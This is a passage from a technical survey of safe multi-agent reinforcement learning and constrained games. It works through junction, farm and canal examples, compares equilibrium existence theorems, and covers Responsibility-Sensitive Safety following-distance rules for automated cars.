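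Finding the best joint action for six agents with five actions each means comparing $5^6 = 15{,}625$ combinations. Li and Azizan update one agent at a time, which takes only 30 comparisons. Their method doesn't guarantee the best policy, but they prove that it converges to a constrained Nash equilibrium.

In the doorway example, the random order of updates can leave the team stuck with a lower reward. Suppose both robots start by waiting. If the first robot updates first, it goes and the team earns a reward of 4. If the second updates first, it goes and the team earns 1. The team then stays there, because the first robot cannot go without a collision and the second would only lower the reward by waiting. A contract selector would try both arrangements and could identify the one that earns more.

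Updating the robots one at a time can also miss part of the feasible region. Suppose two robots are carrying a load towards an edge, and the load stays safe if both brake but swings over the edge if only one does. If neither brakes at first, neither can improve the safety value alone. The method then treats a safe state as unsafe, which loses reward but does not make an unsafe state count as safe.

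For robots with continuous actions, Li and Azizan use neural networks in an algorithm called MADAC. Because MADAC can't check every action, it gives each agent a multiplier that penalizes actions with low safety values. The theorem does not cover MADAC.

The tests of MADAC used three jointed robots, each divided among agents in two ways, with limits on speed and posture and, for the ant, walls to avoid. Over five seeds, MADAC earned considerably more reward than MACPO and MAPPO-Lagrangian, with as few violations or fewer. On the ant, it earned about as much as HASAC, which ignores safety, and had far fewer violations. Some of MADAC's advantage over MACPO and MAPPO-Lagrangian may come from HASAC, since MADAC builds on it and the other two do not.

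However, MADAC does not keep its robots safe while they learn. On the HalfCheetah, it first learned to run fast, heavily violating the speed limit, and only later slowed down. MACPO had fewer violations early on. Such early violations may be acceptable in a simulator, but a real robot would still need a shield.

### The same safe set with separate goals

*Safe distributed generalized Nash equilibrium seeking via control barrier functions* (Meng, Li and Pavel, 2026) keeps agents inside a shared safe set while each pursues its own objective. Each agent knows its objective and continuously adjusts its decision to improve it, rather than learning by trial and error. Neighbouring agents exchange Lagrange multipliers as they do this.

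The usual multiplier method guarantees that such agents respect the shared limit once they reach the equilibrium, but not on the way there. Meng and colleagues add a control barrier function, which restricts how fast the agents may approach the limit. If $g(x) \le 0$ is the rule, the decisions have to change so that

$$\frac{d}{dt}\,g(x) \le -\alpha\, g(x).$$

For example, the two farms that share a well may not pump more than 1 in total, so $g = x_1 + x_2 - 1$. With $\alpha = 1$ and a total of 0.8, the total may rise at a rate of at most 0.2. At a total of 1 it may not rise at all, but one farm can still pump more if the other pumps less at the same time. The robots at the doorway could not make such an exchange because they updated one at a time.

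Meng and colleagues prove that the agents never leave the safe set and that they converge to the particular equilibrium in which every agent has the same multiplier for the shared limits. The proof assumes that the agents start in the safe set, the limits are linear, time is continuous and the objectives are suitably curved. In a simulated market with four companies, the ordinary multiplier method exceeded a capacity limit at the start, while the barrier method never did. The barrier method also worked when each company knew only its neighbours' decisions and had to estimate the rest.

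The method is also extended to agents with momentum, whose velocity cannot change instantly. The theorem for this case requires only a safe starting position, which is not enough. An agent that starts at the edge of the safe set and is moving outwards will leave the set whatever it does next, so its initial velocity must be safe too.

Earlier work cited by Meng and colleagues used the same kind of barrier for a single optimiser and for groups with a common objective. It works just as well mathematically when agents have separate objectives, but an agent may then have less reason to cooperate. Suppose the two farms' benefits are $3x_1 - x_1^2$ and $2x_2 - x_2^2$, and they start with 0.25 and 0.75. This division uses all the water, so it is already a constrained Nash equilibrium, but the method moves the farms to 0.75 and 0.25, where both face a price of 1.5. The total benefit rises from about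 1.6 to 2.1, but the second farm's benefit falls from 0.94 to 0.44. A controller that served only the second farm would do better to ignore the price and keep its water.

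## Two drivers at a junction with separate goals

Two automated cars from rival makers keep meeting at a narrow junction. Each time, each car either goes or waits. Driver 1, the program that controls the first car, goes with probability $p$, and driver 2 goes with probability $q$. Each driver's reward is its own probability of going. It is dangerous for both to go at once, so the probability of this must not exceed 0.1. If the drivers randomise independently, that probability is $pq$.

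Neither driver's reward depends on collisions, so only the limit makes either driver wait. Real drivers also want to avoid a crash for their own sake, but leaving that out of the rewards makes the limit's effect easier to see.

### One limit for both drivers

Suppose first that the limit is shared, so neither driver may make a change that takes $pq$ above 0.1. If $pq$ is below 0.1, at least one driver sometimes waits and could gain by going a little more often without breaking the limit, so this is not an equilibrium. If $pq$ is exactly 0.1, a driver could gain only by going more often, which would break the limit. The constrained Nash equilibria are therefore all the points with $pq = 0.1$, from $(1, 0.1)$ to $(0.1, 1)$.

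| Driver 1 goes ($p$) | Driver 2 goes ($q$) | Total reward | Both wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 1.1 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.40 |
| 0.316 | 0.316 | 0.63 | 0.47 |
| 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.40 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 1.1 | 0 |

The two conveyor belts also had a curve of equilibria, but both controllers had the same reward, so the same point was best for both. At the junction, any move along the curve helps one driver and hurts the other.

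The symmetric point is the only one that treats the drivers equally, and it has the lowest total reward on the curve. The total equals the probability that at least one driver goes plus the probability that both go. These probabilities can't exceed 1 and 0.1 respectively, so the total can't exceed 1.1. The two ends of the curve reach this maximum because one driver always goes, whereas at the symmetric point the junction is empty 47 per cent of the time.

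A team that maximised $p + q$ would choose one of the ends, which are equally good. It might prefer the symmetric point in the middle if it also cared about equality. In a test game with almost the same limit ($x_1x_2 \le 0.15$), Jordan and Kamgarpour give two agents a common reward that includes a penalty on the squared difference between their contributions. With a penalty of $a(p-q)^2$ at the junction, the symmetric point becomes the team's best choice among independent policies once $a$ reaches about 0.79.

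Drivers with separate rewards have no such common measure, and the definition of equilibrium does not determine which equilibrium they reach, but the order in which they commit can. If the first maker announces that its car always goes, and driver 2 believes it, driver 2's best feasible reply is to go a tenth of the time. The first to commit gets the better outcome, but only because the other driver respects the limit.

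Learning speed can have a similar effect. Suppose both drivers start by always waiting and raise their probabilities steadily, driver 1 twice as fast as driver 2. They reach the limit at $p = 0.447$ and $q = 0.224$. After that, neither can go more often, so the faster learner keeps twice the reward of the slower one.

### A traffic light

With a traffic light, both drivers can get a good reward. Suppose the light shows green to both with probability 0.1, to only driver 1 with probability 0.45, and to only driver 2 with probability 0.45. Each driver then goes 55 per cent of the time, and the total is again 1.1. Choosing between the two ends of the curve with a fair coin gives the same joint probabilities. The risk is 0.1 at both ends, so it is also 0.1 when the coin decides between them.

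The light is useful only if the drivers obey it. Boufous, El-Azouzi and colleagues (2023), in *Constrained Correlated Equilibria*, define what this requires. A signalling device recommends a joint action $\mathbf{a}$ with probability $\mu(\mathbf{a})$, and each agent sees only its own part $a_i$. An agent may consider any rule $\beta$ that replaces its recommended actions with others. The device forms a *constrained correlated equilibrium* if obeying it meets the limit and, for every agent $i$,

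$$\sum_{\mathbf{a}} \mu(\mathbf{a})\, r_i(\mathbf{a}) \;\ge\; \sum_{\mathbf{a}} \mu(\mathbf{a})\, r_i(\beta(a_i), \mathbf{a}_{-i})$$

for every $\beta$ that still meets the limit when the other agents obey.

The traffic light passes this test. When it signals driver 1 to wait, driver 2 always goes, so driver 1 would cause the dangerous event every time it went anyway. Obeying the light already uses the whole allowance of 0.1, so driver 1 would have to offset this added risk by sometimes waiting when signalled to go. Driver 2 goes on only 18 per cent of those occasions, so driver 1 would have to give up 5.5 turns for each one it gained.

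Without the limit, both drivers would ignore the light, since each earns more by always going. The light is therefore not an ordinary correlated equilibrium, which is defined without limits. Boufous and colleagues use another game to show that a constrained correlated equilibrium need not be an ordinary one.

Boufous and colleagues also discuss their own junction example, in which a driver earns 1 for going alone, 0 for waiting and −1 if both go. A light shows green to one driver and red to the other, and the rule requires exactly one of them to go. Going on green and waiting on red is an equilibrium under this rule, but so is the reverse, because the rule limits only the outcome and not how drivers respond to each colour. They also consider a stricter rule that prescribes the response to each colour, which leaves only the usual convention.

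A cautious designer might prefer a light that never lets both drivers go. Each driver would then go half the time, for a total of 1. Under the limit of 0.1, this light passes the test of Boufous and colleagues, because $\beta$ has to replace an action completely, and going on every red would raise the risk to 0.5. But learned policies are often random. A driver that went on one red in five would raise the risk only to 0.1 and its own reward to 0.6. If both drivers did this, the risk would be 0.2, twice the limit. So a light that never lets both drivers go also needs a strict limit on risk, at least when the drivers can randomise.

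#### Learning to obey

Many algorithms for learning correlated equilibria check one signal at a time, measuring how much an agent would have gained by acting differently whenever it received that signal. Boufous and colleagues show that this is not enough when agents face a constraint, because an agent may have to change its responses to two signals together.

Suppose driver 1 sees red a tenth of the time, and driver 2 always goes then. The rest of the time driver 1 sees green, and driver 2 goes a tenth of the time. Driver 1 has learned to go on red and wait on green, which gives it a reward of 0.1 at a risk of 0.1. If it also starts going on green, the risk rises to 0.19, and if it only stops going on red, its reward falls to zero. Making both changes raises its reward to 0.9 and lowers the risk to 0.09. An algorithm that tests the changes separately would leave driver 1 going on red and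 waiting on green.

### A separate limit for each driver

Now suppose the limits are individual. The first maker allows its car a probability of 0.1 for the dangerous event, and the second allows 0.3. Both limits apply to the same event, but each driver has to respect only its own. When both probabilities are above zero, the drivers' best replies are

$$p = \min\{1,\ 0.1/q\}, \qquad q = \min\{1,\ 0.3/p\}.$$

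At an equilibrium, driver 2 would wait only if its own limit forced it to, which would make $pq = 0.3$ and break driver 1's limit. Driver 2 therefore always goes, and driver 1 can go only a tenth of the time, so the only equilibrium is $(0.1, 1)$.

The more careful driver does all the waiting. The risk is 0.1, as under the shared limit, so the second maker's laxer limit affects who waits but does not make the junction more dangerous once the drivers have settled. Removing driver 2's limit would not change this equilibrium.

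The path to that outcome is less safe. Suppose both drivers start at 0.3, with a risk of 0.09, and take turns choosing their best replies. Driver 1 moves up to 0.333. Driver 2 then moves to 0.9, and this change alone raises the risk to 0.3, three times driver 1's limit. Driver 1 has to drop to 0.111, driver 2 moves to 1, and driver 1 ends at 0.1.

Even a small difference between the individual limits can eliminate all but one equilibrium. If both limits are 0.1, each driver faces the same restrictions as under the shared limit, and every point on the curve is again an equilibrium. Raising driver 2's limit to 0.101 leaves only $(0.1, 1)$.

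This gives a maker a reason to choose a slightly laxer limit than its rival. The driver with the laxer limit gets a reward of 1, while the other gets the value of its own limit. If the makers cared only about this reward, each would keep setting a laxer limit than the other until neither limit had any effect and both cars always went. A regulator could stop this by capping the limits at 0.1. Both makers would then choose 0.1, but the limits would be equal again and the regulator would still not have decided who waits.

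The traffic light also stops working when the drivers have different individual risk limits. Driver 2 could go through 44 per cent of its red lights, which would raise its reward from 0.55 to 0.75 and the risk to 0.3. That risk is within driver 2's limit but exceeds driver 1's.

To meet both individual limits, a team's joint policies would have to keep the risk at or below 0.1. The team could still choose either end of the curve, including $(1, 0.1)$, where driver 2 waits to keep the risk within driver 1's limit. With separate rewards, that point is not an equilibrium, because driver 2 would raise $q$ to 0.3.

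### When an equilibrium has to exist

Solving the junction by hand shows that it has equilibria. For larger games, people usually check the conditions of an existence theorem instead. The oldest such theorem for limits that depend on other agents dates from 1952 and is reprinted as Debreu (2013), *A social equilibrium existence theorem*.

The theorem allows individual limits as long as every agent has a feasible reply to whatever the others do. Each agent's feasible replies must form a convex set, which for a single number means an interval, and this set must change continuously with the others' actions. The rewards must be continuous and suitably curved in the agent's own action.

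Kenneth Arrow and Debreu used the theorem to prove that a competitive market has an equilibrium. In their model, a consumer's limit is a budget, which depends on prices. A consumer always has a feasible reply because it can keep what it already owns, whatever the prices are. A driver at the junction also always has a feasible reply, which is to wait every time. Debreu's theorem therefore applies whether the drivers share a limit of 0.1 or have individual limits of 0.1 and 0.3.

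Jordan and Kamgarpour give an example of what can go wrong when an agent has no feasible reply. Two agents each choose a number between 0 and 1 and want it to be as low as possible. Agent 1's limit requires agent 2's number to be at least 0.5, and vice versa. The agents could be two factories on a canal, each taking in water that the other has discharged. Their numbers would be the shares of waste they filter, and each factory would have a limit on the dirt in the water it takes in.

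If both factories filter half their waste, both limits hold. But either factory can switch off its filter without making its own intake dirtier, so it will. The other factory then exceeds its limit and can do nothing about it. This game has no equilibrium, even though all its rewards and limits are linear. If both limits were shared, neither factory could switch off its filter, and filtering half would be an equilibrium.

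#### Shared limits and the shape of the safe region

*Existence and Uniqueness of Equilibrium Points for Concave N-Person Games* (Rosen, 1965) requires the set of joint choices allowed by the shared limits to be convex, meaning that any weighted average of two feasible joint choices must also be feasible. This condition replaces the requirement for a feasible reply.

The two farms that share a well meet this condition, because a blend of two safe divisions of the water is also safe. The junction does not meet it, because both ends of the curve are feasible but halfway between them each driver goes with probability 0.55 and the risk is 0.30, above the limit. Products like $pq$ generally cause this problem, and they appear whenever agents randomise separately and a limit applies to the probability of a joint action.

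With a traffic light, the drivers choose four joint probabilities instead of $p$ and $q$. The probability that both go is then one of the four, and the set of joint probabilities that keep it at or below 0.1 is convex. Boufous and colleagues state a theorem that a constrained correlated equilibrium exists whenever the set of permitted joint probabilities is convex, closed and not empty.

The proof has a gap because it relies on a function being continuous when it is not. The function shifts probability towards every feasible change that would benefit some agent. Suppose driver 1 always waits and driver 2 goes with probability 0.1. Driver 1 may then switch to always going, so the function shifts probability towards that change. If driver 2 goes with probability 0.101, the change is no longer feasible, and the shift towards it abruptly disappears. The theorem may still be true, and the traffic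 light is an equilibrium in any case.

#### Safe regions that are not convex

The existence theorem of Jordan and Kamgarpour also covers shared limits. It requires each agent's feasible replies to form a convex set when the other agents' choices stay fixed, but the whole feasible region need not be convex. The junction meets this condition because, for any fixed $q$, the feasible values of $p$ run from zero to some maximum. The theorem also requires that each agent can move back from any limit the agents have reached, which either driver can do by going less often.

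In the usual proof, all agents switch to their best replies at the same time, and the goal is to find a point where nobody moves. At the junction, switching together can take the drivers out of the safe region. If both drivers go with probability 0.2, the best reply for each is 0.5, but if both switch, the risk is 0.25. Jordan and Kamgarpour let the agents switch one after another instead. Driver 1 moves to 0.5, and 0.2 is then already driver 2's best reply.

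Jordan and Kamgarpour still need a fixed-point theorem, which guarantees that a mapping leaves some point where it is. The most familiar of these theorems require a convex region. Jordan and Kamgarpour use an older one for regions that can shrink continuously to a single point while staying within their original boundaries. They show that the region can shrink this way by moving one agent at a time to the centre of its feasible choices.

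Their theorem also applies when the safe region is in separate pieces. In one example, two agents each choose a number between 0 and 1, and both numbers must be above 0.5 or both below it, by some margin, somewhat as two cars in a convoy must pass an obstacle on the same side. If one agent chose exactly 0.5, the other would have no feasible reply, so Debreu's condition fails, and so does Rosen's. The proof gives an equilibrium in each piece. Agents that learn in small steps without breaking the limit will stay in the piece where they start, even if both would prefer the other.

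The three theorems cover different versions of the junction.

| Limit at the junction | Debreu | Rosen | Jordan and Kamgarpour | Equilibria |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| shared, 0.1 | applies | region not convex | applies | every point with $pq = 0.1$ |
| individual, 0.1 and 0.3 | applies | needs a shared limit | needs a shared limit | $(0.1, 1)$ |
| shared, 0 | replies jump | region not convex | a driver may be unable to move back | $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$ |

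In the last row, the drivers must never both go. Driver 1 can go as often as it likes if driver 2 always waits, but must always wait if driver 2 goes with any positive probability. Two equilibria exist, although none of the theorems applies. The compromises in the middle of the curve are gone, so the drivers need a signal to take turns.

An equilibrium that exists may also be hard to find. Jordan and Kamgarpour cite a proof that under shared limits of this kind, even finding a feasible starting point can be intractable. The drivers avoid this problem because they can start by waiting, and Jordan and Kamgarpour's learning algorithm assumes that the agents have a safe starting point.

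### Equal multipliers

When there are many equilibria, researchers often pick one by requiring all agents to have the same Lagrange multiplier for the shared limit. A driver's multiplier measures how much the driver would gain per unit increase in the limit. If the limit rose by a small amount $\varepsilon$, driver 1 could go $\varepsilon/q$ more often, so its multiplier is $1/q$. Driver 2's is $1/p$. At $(0.5, 0.2)$, the multipliers are 5 and 2.

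Rosen studied equilibria in which the players' multipliers are in a fixed proportion. The simplest case is equal multipliers. If the feasible region is convex and the rewards satisfy a strict curvature condition, each proportion gives exactly one equilibrium.

The two farms from the control barrier example meet both conditions. Equal multipliers gave them 0.75 and 0.25 of the water, the division with the highest total benefit. If the first farm's multiplier has to be twice the second's, each farm gets half. The total benefit then falls from about 2.1 to 2, while the second farm's benefit rises from 0.44 to 0.75. Whoever chooses the proportion between the multipliers is therefore also choosing how to divide the water.

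At the junction, both of Rosen's conditions fail, and requiring equal multipliers no longer gives a single solution. When both drivers sometimes wait, their multipliers are $1/q$ and $1/p$, which are equal only at the symmetric point, where both are 3.16. The multipliers can also be equal at the two ends of the curve. At $(1, 0.1)$, driver 1 always goes, and any multiplier from 0 to 10 is consistent with that choice, including driver 2's multiplier of 1. Requiring equal multipliers therefore leaves three points on the curve: the symmetric point, which has the lowest total reward, and the two ends, which have the highest.

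A learning algorithm that applies the same multiplier $\lambda$ to both drivers would probably not settle at the symmetric point. Driver 1 gains $1 - \lambda q$ each time it goes instead of waiting, where the penalty $\lambda q$ depends on how often driver 2 goes. At the symmetric point this gain is zero. If driver 2 happens to go slightly less often, driver 1 gains from going more often, which makes going less attractive to driver 2. A small difference between the drivers therefore tends to grow until one of them always goes.

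#### Reading a driver's wishes from its behaviour

The assumption of equal multipliers also matters when researchers infer drivers' objectives from their behavior. Ren and Kamgarpour (2026), in *Inverse Linear Quadratic Gaussian Games*, start from an observed equilibrium and calculate which objectives could have produced it. In their main example, two cars each try to follow their own path, subject to a shared constraint that the probability of getting too close stays small at every step. The paper replaces this constraint with a stricter linear one on the cars' expected positions.

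If a car turns sharply, the method should show whether it turned to pursue its own goal or only to avoid the other car. The method first calculates a term for each car that combines the car's own goal with the effect of the collision limit. It then calculates the multipliers, which give the size of that effect, and subtracts the effect from the combined term. Ren and Kamgarpour assume that all agents have the same multipliers, because the limits are shared.

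However, drivers who share a limit can have different multipliers, as the point $(0.5, 0.2)$ shows. Both drivers value going equally there, but driver 2 goes less often. An analyst who observed them and assumed a common multiplier $\lambda$ would infer that going is worth $0.2\lambda$ to driver 1 and $0.5\lambda$ to driver 2, and would wrongly conclude that driver 2 wants to go two and a half times as much as driver 1.

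Ren and Kamgarpour tested the method on 100 random games with three agents over 20 steps. Every agent's objective favoured staying near position 0, but neighbours had to stay at least 0.5 apart on average. The recovered objectives closely reproduced the agents' policies and paths. These games have common multipliers, so the tests don't cover cases where one agent gives way more than another.

The difficulty appears with two drivers and a single step. Both want to stop at position 0, equally strongly, but driver 1 must stop at least 0.5 ahead of driver 2. With equal multipliers, they would stop at 0.25 and −0.25. It is also an equilibrium for driver 2 to stop at 0 and driver 1 at 0.5. An analyst who sees this second outcome and assumes equal multipliers will infer preferred positions that add up to 0.5, whatever the multiplier is. At least one driver then appears to prefer a position other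 than 0, and the analyst would expect that driver to go there even on an empty road.

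## Traffic rules for automated cars

Road rules specify when each driver must wait, whereas the limit at the junction only capped the chance that both drivers go. A car on a side road gives way to traffic on the main road, and a car that follows another keeps its distance. Each driver can check these rules alone, without knowing the other driver's reward. When the junction has many equilibria, a priority rule selects one, as the traffic light did.

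### Why a large penalty is not enough

The obvious way to make a learning car safe is to subtract a large number from its reward whenever it crashes. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2016), in *Safe, Multi-Agent, Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving*, show why this fails when crashes are very rare. Suppose an attempt to overtake earns between −1 and 1 if nobody gets hurt and $-r$ if it ends in an accident, which happens with probability $p$. Accidents then lower the expected reward by $pr$. If $pr$ is small, the car may learn to drive recklessly, because reckless overtaking succeeds more often. The penalty $r$ therefore has to be much larger than $1/p$. But the variance of the reward is then

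$$\operatorname{Var}[R] \approx p\,r^2,$$

which is larger than $r$ itself.

If an accident has a probability of one in a billion and a penalty of ten billion, accidents lower the expected reward by 10. The variance, however, is about $10^{11}$, so estimating the average reward with a standard error of 1 takes around a hundred billion trial runs. Almost every batch of training data contains no accident, and the rare batch that does contain one overwhelms everything else the car has learned.

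Separating the cost from the reward does not remove this difficulty, because a multiplier rises only when the training data contain accidents, and the car has on average one accident per billion runs.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues therefore take safety out of the learning problem. They split the policy into a learned part $\pi^{(D)}_\theta$ and a fixed part $\pi^{(T)}$:

$$\pi_\theta = \pi^{(T)} \circ \pi^{(D)}_\theta.$$

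The learned part maps the traffic to "desires": a target speed, a position across the lanes and, for every other car, whether to give way to it, go ahead of it or stay clear of it. The fixed part, a planner, then picks the car's path for the next second. It uses the path that best fits the desires among those that satisfy hard constraints, such as staying on the road and not being close to another car's predicted position at nearly the same moment. Like a shield, the planner determines the final action, so badly trained desires should make the ride unpleasant but not unsafe.

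They tested this on a double merge, where cars arrive from two sides and some from each side have to cross to the other within a short distance. They first trained the learned part to imitate human drivers, then trained it further in a simulator. One group of cars learned while another kept its policy fixed, and the groups swapped roles for ten rounds. The reward also included the comfort of surrounding drivers. The paper gives no crash figures and calls the test a demonstration rather than a reproducible experiment.

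The planner's weak point is its predictions. It keeps the car away from where it predicts other vehicles will be, but their drivers may do something else.

### Duties in place of a shared aim

A year later, Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua replaced the predictions with a worst case in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017). They work at Mobileye, which makes driver-assistance systems, and call their model Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS).

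No car can guarantee that nobody will ever hit it. A car in the middle lane of a full motorway has no way out if a neighbour swerves into it, and the only way to avoid such situations is to stay in the car park. RSS therefore asks that a car never *cause* an accident. It starts from the duty of care in tort law, the law of compensation for harm, and turns it into five rules:

1. Do not hit anyone from behind.
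2. Do not cut in recklessly.
3. Treat right of way as something others give you, and never take it by force.
4. Be careful where you cannot see well.
5. If you can avoid an accident without causing another one, you must.

The model then defines when two cars are in danger and what each must do. They are in danger only if they are too close both along the road and sideways. Cars driving side by side are always too close along the road, so they are in danger once they drift too close sideways, and they must then stop drifting toward each other. For cars in the same lane, the danger begins when the gap between them gets too short, and the car behind must brake.

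The duties are deliberately unequal. The car behind must keep a safe gap, while the car ahead only has to avoid braking harder than an agreed maximum. If the car ahead also had to speed up whenever another car approached fast from behind, it might have to accelerate for that car and brake for the one in front at the same time. Without this extra requirement, a car can work out its duty to each neighbour separately, then obey the lowest of the resulting upper limits on its acceleration.

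Keeping a safe gap between two cars is a coupled constraint because it depends on how both drive. Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) turns it into individual limits that each driver can meet whatever the others do within assumed bounds. The two factories on the canal had no such limits, because neither could clean its own intake.

### The safe following distance

For two cars driving in the same direction, the worst case is that the car ahead brakes as hard as the model allows while the car behind is still speeding up. The car behind then notices and brakes, perhaps only gently. The gap has to be long enough for both to stop without touching:

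$$d_{\min} = \left[v_r\rho + \tfrac12 a_{\text{acc}}\,\rho^2 + \frac{(v_r+\rho\, a_{\text{acc}})^2}{2\,b_{\min}} - \frac{v_f^2}{2\,b_{\max}}\right]_+$$

Here $v_r$ and $v_f$ are the speeds of the rear and front cars, $\rho$ is the rear car's response time, and $a_{\text{acc}}$ is its maximum allowed acceleration during that time. The rear car then brakes at $b_{\min}$ or harder, while the front car brakes no harder than $b_{\max}$. The plus sign means that a negative result counts as zero.

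Suppose two cars are driving at 30 m/s (108 km/h), one behind the other. The rear car takes 0.5 s to respond, may accelerate at up to 2 m/s² during that time, and then brakes at 4 m/s² or more. The front car brakes at 8 m/s² at most. In the worst case, the rear car travels 15.25 m and reaches 31 m/s before it starts to brake, then needs another $31^2/8 = 120.1$ m to stop. The front car stops in $30^2/16 = 56.3$ m. The safe gap is therefore about 79 m, or 2.6 seconds of driving at 30 m/s.

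The result depends heavily on the assumptions. Changing one at a time gives the following gaps.

| Assumption | Safe gap |
|---|---|
| as above | 79 m |
| the rear car responds in 1 s | 103 m |
| the rear car brakes at 6 m/s² or harder | 39 m |
| the rear car brakes at 8 m/s² or harder | 19 m |
| the front car may brake at 10 m/s² | 90 m |
| the front car may stop instantly | 135 m |

The proof behind the formula requires $b_{\min}$ to be smaller than $b_{\max}$, although Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues also suggest a larger $b_{\min}$ for robotic cars, which brake better than people. If the rear car is sure to brake at 10 m/s² and the front car brakes at 8 m/s², the formula gives a safe distance of 7.05 m. But the gap shrinks by 7.5 m before the two speeds are equal, so the cars collide while both are still moving. The definition of a safe distance is still sound, but calculating it requires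 a different formula.

### No collisions if everyone complies

The central claim of RSS is that no collision occurs if all drivers follow its rules. The proof considers any two cars that start at a safe distance. If the distance later becomes unsafe, it was safe a moment before, and a safe distance is defined so that the required response from that point prevents a collision. The cars then return to a safe distance or stop, and the same argument applies again. The proof covers all pairs of cars at once because a car's duties to different neighbours never conflict.

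*Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) formalizes RSS in KeYmaera X, a theorem prover for systems that combine decisions with continuous motion. It proves part of the claim, that cars following RSS don't collide along the direction of the road.

At junctions, priority determines which car has to brake. A car on the side road is at a safe distance as long as it can still stop before the main road. If it has already pulled out, far enough ahead for a car on the main road to brake in time, the car on the main road must brake. A green light also gives a car priority, but does not allow it to hit someone who is stuck in the junction.

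A driver is responsible for an accident if it did not respond as the rules require. When two cars that can see each other collide, at least one of them must have broken these rules. An investigator can therefore compute who is to blame from recorded speeds and positions, at least if everyone agrees on the assumed braking and response times.

If a car at a blind corner had to allow for a hidden car travelling at any speed, it could never pull out. RSS lets it assume that hidden cars are travelling at a reasonable speed, and requires it to keep to a reasonable speed where others cannot see it. On a motorway, a car may assume that the car ahead is keeping a safe distance from whatever is in front of it. But if the car ahead swerves at the last moment around a stationary car, the car behind may crash into the stationary one. The car behind made a permitted assumption, and the car that swerved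 was not part of the collision. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues concede that nobody is clearly responsible in this case.

They prove that this cannot happen if all drivers comply, since the car ahead would have braked earlier. The printed proof covers only cars hidden behind other cars. Where buildings or fences block the view, the result depends on everyone keeping to the assumed speeds.

### Caution, pushy drivers and disputed numbers

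A gap of 79 m looks excessive. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues note that motorway drivers commonly keep much less than 45 m at this speed. If cars are 5 m long, a lane carries about 1,300 cars an hour with gaps of 79 m and about 2,200 with gaps of 45 m.

Better brakes and quicker responses shorten the gap, as the table shows. RSS also allows an automated car to pull out in front of others if they have room to brake. The RSS paper rejects a stricter reading of the duty of care, under which a car could change lanes only if nobody else had to slow down at all. *Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) translates RSS into a logic of obligations and describes it as an obligation to avoid aggressive driving combined with a permission to drive assertively.

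People may still take advantage of a car that always brakes. If a driver cuts in too closely, the fifth rule requires the automated car to avoid the crash if it can. The car must then restore its gap, which the next driver can move into. Under RSS, the driver who cut in is to blame, but only if there is an accident. Usually there is none, and the pushy driver arrives earlier, like the driver who committed first at the junction. Assigning blame after a crash does not correct this, but fines for cutting in might.

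The concern about hidden road users is more serious because RSS limits fault rather than harm. A car with a green light may pass a crossing at normal speed while a pedestrian waits on the pavement. If the pedestrian steps out when the car can no longer stop, the car is not responsible under RSS, even though the pedestrian is just as badly hurt. The assumed speeds in RSS can depend on the place, so a regulator could make cars pass a school more slowly than an industrial estate. That decision depends on how much delay a city will accept to protect people who make mistakes, which cannot be determined mathematically.

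Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to set all these numbers. IEEE 2846, a 2022 standard from the engineering association IEEE, lists the assumptions about other road users that a safety model for automated driving has to include, such as how hard the car ahead may brake. It does not set values for these assumptions or require RSS. Two makers could both follow the standard, but if one assumed that the car ahead brakes at up to 8 m/s² and the other assumed 10 m/s², their gaps would be 79 and 90 m. As with the individual limits at the junction, the maker with the laxer assumption gains an advantage.

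*Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (2022), an introduction to the model, cites work that calibrates the model's parameters with recordings of everyday driving and other work that extends it to cars with uncertain perception.

### Three ways to train several cars

RSS does not specify how a car learns to drive well within the rules. Researchers who train several cars together have mostly used other kinds of limits, or none. *Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Bilevel Optimization in Autonomous Driving* (Zheng and Gu, 2024) makes one car the leader and the other the follower. *Incentivizing Safer Actions in Policy Optimization for Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Hazra, Dasgupta and Dey, 2025) includes an experiment in the MetaDrive driving simulator where cars learn from the sum of all their rewards. *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues,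 2025) uses self-play, in which copies of one policy drive all the cars and each copy collects its own reward.

| Approach | Who owns the reward | Who owns the limit | Can a car trade the rule for speed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| RSS | left open | each car has its own duties | no |
| Zheng and Gu | each car | each car | only up to its limit on expected cost |
| Hazra and colleagues | all cars together, in training | each limit belongs to a type of cost | yes, if the gain exceeds a fixed price |
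| Cusumano-Towner and colleagues | each car | nobody, since there are only penalties | yes |

#### A leader and a follower

In Zheng and Gu's tests, each car receives a reward of 2 for keeping its speed between 8 and 12. The first car to cross the finish line receives another 10, and the second receives 5. A collision has a cost of 5, which counts toward the colliding car's own cost limit. Keeping this limit separate from the reward prevents a car from offsetting a collision by finishing first. If the cost were subtracted from the reward instead, finishing first with a collision would be worth as much as finishing second without one.

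For cars with a few discrete actions, the method is called Constrained Stackelberg Q-learning. The leader and follower cars each learn to estimate the future reward and cost of every joint action. With five actions each (change lane left or right, speed up, slow down, carry on), the two cars have 25 joint actions. For each of the leader's actions, the method finds the follower's best reply within the follower's cost limit. It then picks the leader's best action within the leader's own limit, given those replies.

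In the merging task, the leader is already on the main road, and the follower joins from a side road that ends at an obstacle. Once training had settled, the cars no longer collided, whereas a similar leader-follower method without safety limits still had collisions in about 10 per cent of runs. At a crossing without traffic lights, where the cars control throttle and steering continuously, a second version of the method received about as much reward as MACPO and was slightly safer.

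The leader usually earns more reward than the follower. On the roundabout, it often takes the shorter inner lane and forces the follower to the outside. The roles determine who gives way, as a priority rule would, but the designer assigns them and the same car benefits every time. The follower also has to know the leader's action before choosing its own. This is easy to arrange in a simulator, but cars from rival makers would have to agree on who leads and share their next actions with each other.

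The convergence proof also makes the strong assumption that the outcome the method selects is the best of all safe joint actions for the leader. This requires the follower's selfish reply to be the one the leader would have chosen for it, which will often be false when their rewards conflict.

#### Summed rewards

MetaDrive gives each car its own reward. Hazra and colleagues add these rewards together when they train the network that estimates how well the cars are doing. This makes the cars a team during training, like the regions that metered traffic into a city core, so a car that lets another pass shares in the benefit.

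Their method has no adjustable multiplier. If $x$ is the amount by which the expected cost exceeds its limit, it adds to the training loss

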